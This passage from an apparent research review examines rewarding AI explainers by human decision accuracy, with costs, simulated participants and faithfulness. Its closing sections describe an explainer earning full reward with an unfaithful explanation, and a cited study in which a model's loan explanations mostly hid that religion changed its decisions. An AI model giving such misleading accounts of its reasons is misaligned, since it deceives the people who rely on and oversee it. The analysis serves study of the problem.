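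From the studies that did measure learning, Adak and colleagues conclude that LLM tutors can teach, depending on how they structure the help and how much learners engage with it. In one randomised trial they cite, an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. Another tutor they cite, Ruffle&Riley, engaged learners more than reading did but gave no significant short-term advantage in learning. In a two-year school experiment, access to Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, didn't by itself lead to much real tutoring.

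The largest trial of a tutoring system that used reinforcement learning took place in ten high schools in Taipei. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave all participants the same five-month Python course and the same chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty for the other half. The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, the highest level they could reach and how fast they learned. It updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts at each problem and the quality of the student's chatbot conversations. It then simulated many sequences of problems and assigned the first problem of the best one.

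The main analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher after adjustment for background (standard error 0.067, p < 0.05), so the data fit a true effect from about 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion assumes learners gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in a school year, a general benchmark that may not suit a Python exam. The effect was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero (0.008) for students who already knew some Python.

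Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts. This extra effort statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain. Because the researchers didn't assign effort at random, they don't claim that it caused the gain. The result is good evidence that better-chosen practice helps beginners, but the study didn't test whether better explanations do, because everyone used the same chatbot.

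The algorithm also maximised the progress predicted by its own model of learning, which the researchers had adjusted using an earlier pilot, rather than the exam scores, which played no part in training. The tutors trained on simulated students didn't learn from measured human gains either. The closest case is Buçinca and colleagues' policy for exercise questions, which learned from people's later unaided answers but could only choose among fixed kinds of help.

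*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) gives a more direct test of explanations, in which an LLM explained each learner's errors individually. Adding these personal explanations to generic ones made no detectable difference to learning, and neither kind was reliably better than showing the correct answer. A reward based on how much more learners gained from the written explanations than from the answer alone would therefore have been hard to distinguish from zero. Learning on the practised skills did improve when a Socratic tutor guided learners to the right answer after each mistake, but those learners spent nearly twice as long practising, which may explain part of the benefit.

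## How many decisions a reliable reward needs, and what they cost

Suppose 65% of tenants judge a lease correctly after reading one explanation and 60% after reading another. If each explanation is scored on one tenant's judgment, the better explanation scores higher 26% of the time and lower 21% of the time. The scores tie the rest of the time, because both tenants are right or both are wrong. A reward based on a single decision would therefore favour the worse explanation almost as often as the better one.

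How many more decisions developers need depends on whether they are comparing two explainers or scoring every explanation an explainer writes during training. The three calculations below are illustrations based on stated assumptions, not published estimates.

### Comparing two explainers

Suppose recipients are 60% accurate with one explainer and 65% accurate with another. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) at the usual 5% significance level. If all decisions are independent, each explainer needs

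$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.65\times0.35)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}470$$

decisions, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

In practice, each person makes several decisions, and some people are better at the task than others. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between people. If each person makes $m$ decisions, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each explainer needs about 2,130 decisions from 213 people.

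The loss can be larger. In the final test, the group given HD-RL's hints made 2,488 decisions, and Shu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 60.4% to 66.8% for its accuracy. About 870 independent decisions would have given an interval that wide. The posts also varied in difficulty, which accounts for some of the extra uncertainty. The test was still large enough to detect HD-RL's lead of roughly 9 to 13 points.

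### Scoring every explanation

Training needs a score for each explanation. Suppose the explanations leave recipients 60% accurate on average, and their true accuracies differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that reflects these true differences. With $n$ decisions per explanation it is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.24/n},$$

where 0.24 is the variance of one right-or-wrong decision. One decision gives a reliability of about 1%, and a hundred give about 51%.

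These figures depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 5 points. If it were 10 points, 25 decisions would be enough for 51%. The standard deviation may have been large in HD-RL's task, given the 28-point gap on AI-written posts between hints about signs of AI and hints about signs of a human, though the hints may not have caused the whole gap. Giving extra weight to the AI's mistakes increases the number of decisions needed, because much of the score then depends on a few decisions.

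A training algorithm can learn from unreliable scores, since random errors tend to cancel over thousands of explanations, but it learns more slowly. When Buçinca and colleagues planned their study of exercise questions, they knew of no guidelines on how much human data reinforcement learning needs. They used a calculator for trials that randomise a treatment many times per person, which recommended 139 people for 24 decision points. They note that the calculator covers the effect of a single treatment, not the quality of a learned policy.

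### The price of a training run

A run the size of HD-RL's makes three passes over 1,130 posts, with eight explanations per post in each pass, so it needs 27,120 scores. At a hundred decisions per score, that is 2.7 million decisions. HD-RL's volunteers made 21,263 decisions in four months, and at that rate they would have needed more than 42 years.

Paid participants are faster. Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, from a company that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying at least $12 an hour. The company adds a fee of one third for universities and about 43% for businesses. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.40 for 33 questions, at a rate of $12.72 an hour, which implies about 21 seconds per question, including the instructions. At that speed and Prolific's recommended rate, a decision costs a university about 9.1 cents:

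| Decisions per explanation | Reliability | Decisions in the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 27,120 | $2,500 |
| 10 | 9% | 271,200 | $25,000 |
| 100 | 51% | 2.7 million | $248,000 |
| 400 | 81% | 10.8 million | $992,000 |

Comparing two finished explainers, with 2,130 decisions each, costs about $390. Human decisions are therefore cheap enough for a final test but expensive as a direct source of reward. Harder tasks widen this difference in cost. If a decision about a lease took ten minutes at the same hourly rate, it would cost $2.67, and the run with a hundred decisions per explanation would cost about $7.2 million.

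Collecting decisions also delays training, because the explainer can't improve until its latest explanations have scores. Shu and colleagues used batches of 128. If each batch held 128 explanations, each update would require 12,800 decisions, or about 73 hours of people's time, and the run would need about 212 updates.

Preference ratings can be much cheaper because a ten-point rating carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer. Suppose the explanations' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individual ratings of the same explanation have a standard deviation of 2. Four ratings per explanation then give a reliability of 50%. The whole run would need about 108,000 ratings, which would cost about $10,000 if rating an explanation took as long as making a decision. On these assumptions, a decision-accuracy reward costs 25 times as much as an approval reward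 of similar reliability. However, the ratings would reliably measure only what people like, which the food-judging experiments showed can be a poor guide to decisions.

### Errors that more data won't remove

Reliability describes random noise, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. Bias pushes scores in the same direction each time, so collecting more decisions in the same way makes the result more precise but no less biased.

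Learning during the task is one source. HD-RL's participants were told the correct answer after every decision, and they improved. In the final test, the log-odds of a correct decision rose by 0.009 per trial. At that rate, someone who is 60% accurate on the fifth trial would be about 64% accurate on the twenty-fifth. An explanation that people mostly saw late in a session would therefore look about 4 percentage points better than an equally good one that they saw early, a difference nearly as large as the assumed spread between explanations.

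Fatigue works against learning, so a single trend over trials measures only their net effect. Showing explanations in random order spreads both effects evenly across them. Removing the feedback would reduce learning but make the experiment less like settings where people discover their mistakes.

Who takes part can bias the scores as well. HD-RL's participants were volunteers who had come to a website about media forensics and could stop whenever they liked. In the first stage they made 8.7 decisions each on average, and only 5% made more than 25. Their decisions may not represent those of people less interested in spotting AI-written text. If readers give up sooner when the hints are tedious, the remaining decisions will also come from unusually patient people.

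In the final test, the four randomly assigned groups ended up with between 119 and 230 members, a spread that would be extremely unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group. Unequal chances would do little harm, but the comparison could be biased if people left some groups more often than others before making a decision. The people who remained averaged a similar number of decisions in every group (10.2 to 11.6), which is somewhat reassuring.

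Paying participants reduces some of these problems, but it also affects who takes part. Prolific cites research suggesting that low pay attracts a narrower group of people, and that avoiding this requires paying roughly $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour studies. It also cites an experiment in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific has a commercial interest in higher pay because its fee is a percentage of what participants earn. At $16 an hour, the 2.7 million decisions would cost about $331,000.

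Excluding careless participants can also distort a comparison. In their first test of the exercise policies, Buçinca and colleagues kept the 316 of 347 people who passed an attention check and typically spent more than four seconds on each question. Such a filter is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but if one explanation encourages people to skim, the filter also removes some of the people that explanation harmed.

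### Getting more from each decision

HD-RL's main remedy was a learned simulator, which predicts decisions about new explanations from decisions about similar ones. The researchers had an average of only 3.9 decisions for each combination of post and hints. With a true spread of 5 points, the mean of 3.9 decisions would have a reliability of about 4%. The simulator pooled all 21,263 decisions, so it could score every explanation in the run. At Prolific's rates, those decisions would have cost about $1,900, compared with $248,000 for a hundred new decisions per explanation.

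The saving from using a simulator depends on new explanations affecting people the same way as similar ones they have already read. When they don't, the simulator makes the same error every time it scores the same text, so repeated scoring can't correct it. Developers can check for this by occasionally collecting decisions from people who have read the explainer's newest explanations.

Using the same items for every explainer reduces another source of error. Suppose items differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a developer tests two explainers on separate sets of 100 items. One set will usually be slightly easier, which adds a standard error of about 2.1 points to the comparison, however many people judge each item. Sharing items cancels most of this error, but cancels all of it only if each item is equally hard with both explainers.

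A *mixed-effects model* makes similar adjustments for people and items at once. A simplified version of the one that Shu and colleagues used is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\text{explainer}+\text{person}+\text{item}+b\times\text{trial},$$

where $b$ measures the change over trials. The model separates a good explanation from a skilled reader or an easy post because people judge several posts and several people judge each post. It assumes that the effects add up in this way and that people's abilities and items' difficulties follow bell-shaped distributions. It also assumes that ability is unrelated to how long people stay. If better readers make more decisions, some of their advantage can look like learning.

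In a *paired design*, each person reads explanations from both explainers, so differences in overall ability cancel out. If each person still makes ten decisions, five with each explainer, and the intraclass correlation is still 0.05, the developer would need about 1,390 decisions per explainer instead of 2,130, and 279 people in total instead of 426. Each person should judge different items with the two explainers, because someone who has already judged a lease may remember the answer.

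Pairing assumes that reading one kind of explanation doesn't change how people decide with the other. HD-RL's hints could easily break this assumption. Someone who learns from one list that balanced phrases suggest an AI author may look for them in later posts, even when the next list doesn't mention them. The worse explainer would then get credit for some of the accuracy people gained from the better one's hints.

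Developers can also ask people for a probability instead of a yes or no. If an explanation raises someone's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 65%, their choice stays the same, but their stated probability rises. If the probabilities people give to the correct answer have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference in the average would take about 250 independent judgements per explainer, compared with 1,470 yes-or-no decisions.

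That saving requires people to use the probability scale carefully and to report what they believe, which a proper scoring rule encourages. If they nearly always answer 0% or 100%, most of the saving disappears. An explanation can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Moving people from 55% to 65% on the correct answer may be useless if they would all have chosen it anyway, so developers should check that gains in stated probability lead to better decisions.

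### Giving promising explanations more readers

Testing every explanation equally wastes many decisions on clearly bad explanations. In *adaptive allocation*, an algorithm shows promising explanations more often while still trying those with little data. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Williams, Kim and colleagues (2016) used this method in *AXIS* for explanations of four mathematics problems. They asked 150 people to solve the problems, write explanations and rate how helpful other people's explanations were. People wrote 60 to 72 explanations per problem, and a filter kept 9 to 12 of them based on their length, the writers' confidence in their own knowledge and how helpful the writers expected the explanations to be.

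For each remaining explanation, AXIS stored a probability distribution for how good it might be. When a new learner arrived, the system drew a random value from each distribution and showed the explanation with the highest value, a method called *Thompson sampling*. The system keeps trying explanations with few ratings, because their wide distributions sometimes produce high values, but it rarely shows explanations with many poor ratings.

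The distributions had the form Beta$(s,f)$, where $s$ counts successes and $f$ counts failures. New explanations started at Beta$(19,1)$, which gave them an optimistic expected rating of 9.5 out of 10. Each rating counted as ten observations, so a rating of 5 added five successes and five failures. Two such ratings changed a new explanation's distribution to Beta$(29,11)$ and lowered its expected rating to 7.25.

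Counting a rating as ten observations assumes that raters mostly agree, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between their ratings of an average explanation. If the standard deviation were actually 2.5, each rating would be worth only four observations, and counting it as ten would make the system settle on a favourite too soon.

Williams and colleagues wanted to reward success on the next problem but considered it too noisy and too dependent on things outside the system's control. A rating was available immediately, had ten levels instead of two, and arguably depended more on the explanation. They acknowledge that people often misjudge how much they understand.

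They then tested the explanations on 524 new people. Accuracy rose by 12 points from the first problems to later ones among people who read AXIS's explanations, weighted by how often AXIS would have shown each one. It rose by 2.7 points among people who saw only the correct answers, and by 2 points among those who read explanations the filter had rejected. AXIS's explanations did not differ significantly from an experienced instructor's.

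This is good evidence that the whole system found useful explanations, but weaker evidence that choosing by ratings helped. The main comparison was with explanations that had failed the filter, so much of the benefit may have come from the filter. Each explanation had only about 30 readers in the test. With a true spread of 5 points and one decision per reader, the reliability is about 24%, too low to show whether the highest-rated explanations taught people the most.

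*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies a bandit algorithm directly to decision errors. Its tool, Modiste, chooses what help to show each person, such as a model's answer, other people's labels, or nothing. It starts with an estimated error rate of 50% for every option and updates the estimates from the person's answers to similar questions. The researchers tested it with 80 people on pictures of animals and questions from subjects such as biology and foreign policy.

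Personalising the help leaves very little data for each choice. If someone answers 40 questions spread evenly over four subjects and two kinds of help, each combination gets five answers, and its estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 22 points. This can be enough when the options differ greatly, as in the study by Bhatt and colleagues, who had corrupted the pictures so that different kinds of help worked better for different animals. It would not be enough to choose between two wordings of an explanation whose effects on accuracy differ by 5 points.

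In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) also used people's results to choose among explanations during a task. For each question in the trivia game Quizbowl, a model picked from candidate explanations and updated its choices from feedback. The selected explanations improved the performance of both experts and crowd workers.

All these systems choose repeatedly among a limited number of options, so each new rating or decision improves the estimate for one of them. Even AXIS, which added new explanations while it was running, had at most 12 per problem. An explainer in training keeps writing new text, and decisions made with one explanation can't be used to evaluate the next unless a model links them. Adaptive allocation also collects more data on some explanations than others, so one that does badly by chance with its first few readers may not be shown to enough others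 to correct its score. If people improve over time, explanations shown more often later in the study will look better than they are. Assigning some readers at random throughout the study gives developers a fair comparison, but some people will still see weak explanations.

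## Whether model recipients stand in for people

Researchers have directly compared how explanations affect student models and people in only a handful of studies, with mixed results.

### Three standards for a substitute

A student model could match people in three ways. The least demanding is *same ranking*, which means that if people decide more accurately after explanation A than after explanation B, the model does too. *Same effect size* means the difference in accuracy between A and B is also the same for the model as for people. *Same errors* means the model makes errors on the same items as people do, and the same explanations correct them.

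Suppose 50%, 55% and 60% of tenants judge a lease correctly after reading three different explanations, while a student model is correct 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The model is more accurate than the tenants, and the choice of explanation affects its accuracy twice as much. Neither difference harms group-relative training when accuracy is the only reward, because the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both cases. The exaggerated effect matters if the reward has other terms. For example, a fixed length penalty would count for half as much relative to accuracy with the model as it would with real tenants.

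A reward based on model recipients must rank explanations of the same item by how much they help people, and get the relative sizes of those effects roughly right. The models' errors must partly overlap with people's, though they don't have to be identical. If a student model answers a question about a lease correctly whichever explanation it reads, its accuracy can't be used to rank explanations of that lease, even if half of all tenants get the question wrong.

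Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be people's accuracy after reading A and B, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the amounts by which the student model's accuracy exceeds theirs. The model's scores then differ by

$$(h_A-h_B)+(b_A-b_B).$$

An excess that is the same for both explanations doesn't affect their ranking. If A is better for people, the model also ranks it first as long as B's excess exceeds A's by less than $h_A-h_B$, A's advantage for people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which compares rankings from 14 models with those from five human studies of explanations, gives conditions of this kind. They are easy to meet when two methods differ by 20 points for people, but much harder when two wordings differ by 2.

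Training makes them harder still. Suppose that among ordinary explanations $h$ and $b$ both have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated, with bell-shaped distributions. The student model's scores then correlate with people's at 0.71, which looks respectable. But the explainer is rewarded for a high total, whether it comes from $h$ or from $b$. On average, the share of an improvement in the model's score that carries over to people is

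$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_b^2},$$

or one half. If training then produces unfamiliar text for which $b$ varies by 15 points, the share falls to a tenth, and a 10-point gain for the student model brings people 1 point. A correct ranking of ordinary explanations is therefore only weak evidence about the explanations that training will produce.

### Giving a model what a participant would see

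Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals, a method for choosing which explanations to test on people, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a small neural network, the *agent*, on the information a participant would see and the correct answers to the participant's questions. They then measure its accuracy on new questions. If the agent does well with one kind of explanation and badly with another, the first contains more usable information for that task.

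New human studies covered two tasks, with 20 online workers for each kind of explanation. Each worker had 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions. In one task, workers saw a piece of furniture's height and length and the price a model gave it, and had to say whether making it longer would raise the price. In the other, they looked at plots of a model's behaviour and had to say whether its training data contained a particular fault, in which missing ages had been replaced by the average age.

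LIME and SHAP both give each feature an importance score. A GAM (generalised additive model) is a simpler model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its scores come from the model itself. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, using the agents with the most data:

| Explanation | Agent, furniture | People, furniture | Agent, data fault | People, data fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
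| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents identified the explanations that helped people most, and the differences between explanations were statistically significant. This is useful because a researcher who tested only SHAP on the furniture task would have concluded that explanations don't help.

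LIME raised the agent's accuracy on the furniture task by 39 points but people's by only 21. The order of the agent's accuracy with SHAP, GAM and no explanation was the exact reverse of people's, though none of those differences was significant in people. Chen and colleagues recommend SimEvals for screening explanations before a human study, not as a replacement for one. They warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, but a training reward constantly depends on small differences.

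The result also depends on the agent. Given 16 training examples, about as many as the workers had, the neural network was 94.5% accurate with LIME on the furniture task. An agent built from decision trees was 48% accurate with 16 examples and 99.6% with 64. A researcher who used the tree-based agent with 16 examples would have discarded LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

For their remaining task, predicting a model's output, Chen and colleagues compared the agent with people in an earlier study, Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Both were most accurate with LIME, less accurate with Anchors (short if-then rules) and least accurate with no explanation. With 32 training examples, the agent's accuracy was 99.8%, 93.5% and 83.7% respectively, while people's was about 82%, 76% and 71%.

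This agreement is weaker than it looks because the agent and the people were tested differently. Hase and Bansal never showed people an explanation of the case they had to predict. The agent did receive one, and LIME's explanation included an estimate of the model's output, which nearly reveals the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only LIME's feature weights, its accuracy fell to 90.8%, below its accuracy with Anchors.

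### Explanations that people could not use

Hase and Bansal designed their study to isolate the effect of explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted people's incomes. In one test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases, then repeated both steps on the same cases with explanations added to the 16 examples. The model was wrong on half of the new cases, so students couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer for each case instead of predicting the model's. In another test, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of a case, before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

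Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. Only two of their 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and they could expect one such result by chance even if no explanation had worked. LIME improved students' predictions of the income model's output by 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20. Explanations that pointed to a similar known example improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points. For film reviews, the changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, none of them distinguishable from zero. Students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably predict whether they would answer correctly.

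The students saw few examples and had to rely on memory, and some said they couldn't retain what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems. Its 173 online participants worked with models that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After guessing the label, participants edited the review to make the model less confident, and could watch its confidence change as they typed. After every two practice questions, they answered a test question without explanations. On average, each person saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

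One of the models was BERT, a neural network whose workings are hard to describe. Arora and colleagues trained a much simpler linear model to copy its labels, and this copy matched BERT on 88.2% of the reviews they had downloaded for the purpose. They then used the copy's word weights as an explanation of BERT, highlighting words in each review. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The table shows how well people did with BERT:

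| Explanation during practice | Correctly guessed BERT's label | Reversed the label by editing, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and list of words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the model's label. A program that adds up the weights of BERT's linear copy would agree with BERT on most reviews, but people who saw many of those weights did little better than chance. People also did little better than chance with a model that was linear to begin with, whose weights fully describe how it works. They guessed its label correctly 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without them.

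The list of words that helped a program predict BERT did make people much better at a different task, changing BERT's label. That task requires knowing only a few influential words, not how hundreds of them add up. Whether a model is a good substitute for people therefore depends on what people have to do with the explanation.

Pruthi and colleagues compared people with their student models more directly. In their film-review experiment, attention highlights had been the most useful for most student models, and LIME's had been among the least useful. They gave 30 online workers 60 reviews each, 40 with highlights and 20 for the test. Workers predicted the model's label 69% of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME's and 75% after random ones.

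Random highlights scored highest, so the study did not confirm the automated ranking, but it doesn't show that people and student models disagree either. The differences were not significant. With ten workers in each group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 13 points, even if every decision was independent, whereas attention beat LIME by only 2.6 points for the student model reported earlier. The tests also used different mixes of reviews. Pruthi and colleagues chose reviews for the workers so that the model was wrong on half of them, while the student models were tested on the usual mix, in which it was wrong on 6.5%.

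### Language models playing the participant

A newer approach is to ask a general-purpose language model to answer as a study participant would, without training it on the task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study comparing two kinds of explanation, with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the human study's conclusions, but agreement depended on the model, its memory of earlier questions and how much its answers varied.

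*ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to compare concept-based explanations, cites this result as evidence that tests with models tend to agree with tests with people, but describes them as an approximation and not a replacement. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* points out that the evidence came from one study in one domain, with models that were not the strongest available. It also objects that reproducing a study's effects is different from ranking several candidate explanations, which developers usually need to do.

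Broader tests of simulated participants are less encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated participants, describes an attempt to repeat 156 published studies with language models. At best, the models reproduced the direction and significance of 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

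To see why the second figure matters, suppose a developer compares 100 pairs of explanations, and 30 of the pairs differ in their effect on people's accuracy. A simulator with both rates would find about 24 of those differences and 58 that don't exist. About 30% of its findings would be real, the same proportion as in the original 100 pairs. This is close to a worst case, because the two rates may come from different models and few of the studies were about explanations. But it shows that, besides counting successful replications, a validation study needs to include pairs that affect people's accuracy equally and check that the simulator finds no difference between them.

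The review also reports that simulated effects tend to be too large. In two collections of studies, the sizes of the simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.85 and 0.5. If every effect were too large by the same factor, their ranking would not change, but a correlation of 0.5 means that the factor varied widely.

Nearly all these tests measure how well recipients predict a model or reproduce a study, not how accurately they decide. Two experiments came closer to measuring decision accuracy by using a model recipient to supply the reward and then testing people on questions with known answers. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training against small verifiers made solutions easier for people to check over successive rounds. In HD-RL, people given hints were about 9 points less accurate when the reward came from Qwen's role-played decisions than when it came from human decisions.

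| Task | Model recipient | Human test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a longer item would cost more (Chen and colleagues) | Network trained on the task | 80 online workers | Agreed on the best explanation but not on the others |
| Detect a fault in training data (Chen and colleagues) | Network trained on the task | 80 online workers | Agreed on the two best explanations |
| Predict an income model (Chen and colleagues; Hase and Bansal) | Network given an explanation of the test case | Students not given one | Same order, but the tests differed |
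| Predict a film-review model (Pruthi and colleagues) | Several networks trained on highlights | 30 online workers | Ranking not confirmed, study too small |
| Predict a hotel-review model (Arora and colleagues) | Linear copy of the model | 173 online workers | Weights that worked for the copy did not help people predict |
| Compare two kinds of explanation (Bombassei De Bona and colleagues) | Seven language models playing participants | One earlier study | Most conclusions reproduced |

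### Why models and people respond differently

Part of the disagreement comes from what the recipient already knows. HD-RL's role-played decisions suggest that a language model that can recognise AI-written text has little use for hints about it. Telling the model to act like someone less capable doesn't reliably solve the problem. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using simulations to improve experimental design, cites earlier work that found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants are more accurate than real ones. GPT-5.4's poor imitation of chess players in Yang and colleagues' tests fits this pattern. People's knowledge can also make a prediction task harder for them. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that someone who can see that a review is negative finds it hard to predict that a model will call it positive.

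Results from models and people can also differ because people can't take in as much information. A network can combine hundreds of word weights exactly and train on thousands of examples, which people can't do in an hour. When Chen and colleagues piloted the furniture task, people struggled with three or more features, so the final version used two. Even then, results varied more among people given LIME's scores (a standard deviation of 28 points) than among people given no explanation (13 points). Chen and colleagues think many workers learned to use the scores and others never did. They advise discounting an agent's accuracy when the explanation is complex.

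People also respond to wording. In another pilot, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score means a measurement contributes to a high price. Several concluded that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which doesn't follow, and used that rule instead of learning from the feedback. The agent received the scores as bare numbers, so the description could not mislead it. A language model reads the wording but may not react to it as people do. *UnexpectedParrots* describes a test in which different models responded differently to the same written instructions, and only one showed the expected pattern that a question's framing affects economists less than other people.

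In the hotel-review study, people followed highlights whether or not they were informative. When people replaced a word for the first time, they chose one of the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67% of the time, yet edits to those words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear copy. A student model trained on many examples would learn to ignore uninformative highlights, so testing explanations on it would underestimate the harm those highlights do to people.

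### What to check before training

Before using a student model to supply the reward, developers need to compare it with people from the intended audience who do the same task with the same information. Both should receive the explanation at the same stage, unlike in the comparison with Hase and Bansal's students. The explanations should come from the explainer that developers plan to train, because a model that can tell LIME from SHAP may still be unable to rank eight paragraphs from the same explainer.

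Scoring every explanation with people would be expensive, but developers can check more cheaply whether the student model is a useful guide. For each of a few hundred items, the explainer writes eight explanations and the student model scores them all. People then read either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring explanation. If the student model is a useful guide, people should decide more accurately with the highest-scoring ones. On the assumptions used earlier, this test costs no more than comparing two finished explainers. Here too, developers should look separately at items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong, and include a third group that reads no explanation.

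Developers who measure the correlation across individual explanations have to allow for noise in the human scores. If a hundred decisions per explanation give a reliability of 51%, even a perfect student model would correlate with the measured human scores at only about $\sqrt{0.51}=0.71$. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.7.

Using several student models also helps, provided they are of different kinds. Pruthi and colleagues got nearly identical rankings from versions of the same network with different settings (an average rank correlation of 0.95), but the correlation was only 0.28 between a large pre-trained model and a much simpler network that learned from the explanations in the same way. Agreement among near-copies is therefore weak evidence about people. Even very different models may agree because of abilities that all models share and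 people lack. Hong and Roth, who used two kinds of model recipient, still call the match with human readers an open question.

Because the explanations change during training, developers need to repeat the test comparing the explanations that score highest and lowest with the student model at several points in the run, using newly written explanations each time. If the student model's scores keep rising while the difference in people's decision accuracy shrinks towards zero, further training is improving explanations only for the model, and developers should stop training or refit the student model to the new human decisions.

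## Whether useful explanations are faithful ones

Even a reward based on real people's decisions does not measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. An explainer can earn the full reward with an unfaithful explanation as long as people who read it decide correctly.

### A postcode explained as income

Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants who seem likely to default, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The model flags one applicant solely because of her postcode, but the explainer tells the officer that her income has fallen by 40% in a year, which is true. The officer refuses the loan. According to the records, this was the right decision, so the explainer receives a reward of 1.

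The officer now believes that the model checks income. The next applicant lives elsewhere and his income has fallen just as far, but the model doesn't flag him. The officer takes this as a sign that the applicant's finances are sound and approves the loan, and the applicant defaults. The first explanation contributed to this mistake, but its score stays at 1 because the reward covers only the decision that the explanation accompanied.

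Testing more flagged applicants might not expose the problem. If the model flags someone from the same postcode who has a steady income, a well-trained explainer can point to that income, and the officer will rightly ignore the flag. The explainer could earn the maximum reward on every flagged applicant without mentioning the postcode.

Real models leave out causes in a similar way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, then changed one detail at a time. When they added a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. For one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it called the debt-to-income ratio too high in one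 and said that good credit outweighed it in the other. Someone reading either explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered. The effect on approvals was small, and the study didn't measure whether the decisions were right.

The opposite failure is a faithful explanation that nobody can use. If the bank's model adds up 400 weighted features, a list of all their contributions would be completely faithful, but an officer with a minute per applicant couldn't tell from it whether to trust the flag. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, make the same point about neural networks, whose full computation a person can't follow. In Arora and colleagues' study, even a linear model's weights hardly helped people predict its output. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on detecting fake reviews, adds that such explanations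 can give people a false sense of understanding. A decision-accuracy reward would rightly score the list of 400 contributions no higher than no explanation.

### Evidence about the case, or the cause of the output

Someone who has to decide only one case may need only good evidence. If a loan officer can confirm that an applicant's income has fallen, it matters little for this loan that the model didn't use that fact when it flagged the application. Guo and colleagues take this view in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, citing earlier work to argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve understanding. Their argument is convincing when readers can check the evidence and see enough of it to notice what the explanation leaves out. Otherwise, readers are partly relying on the model's flag, so they need to know whether it has a sensible basis.

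Oversight requires explanations that give the real cause of a decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of this rule, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An explanation that cited income when the model had used the postcode would break the rule, even if refusing the loan was the right decision.

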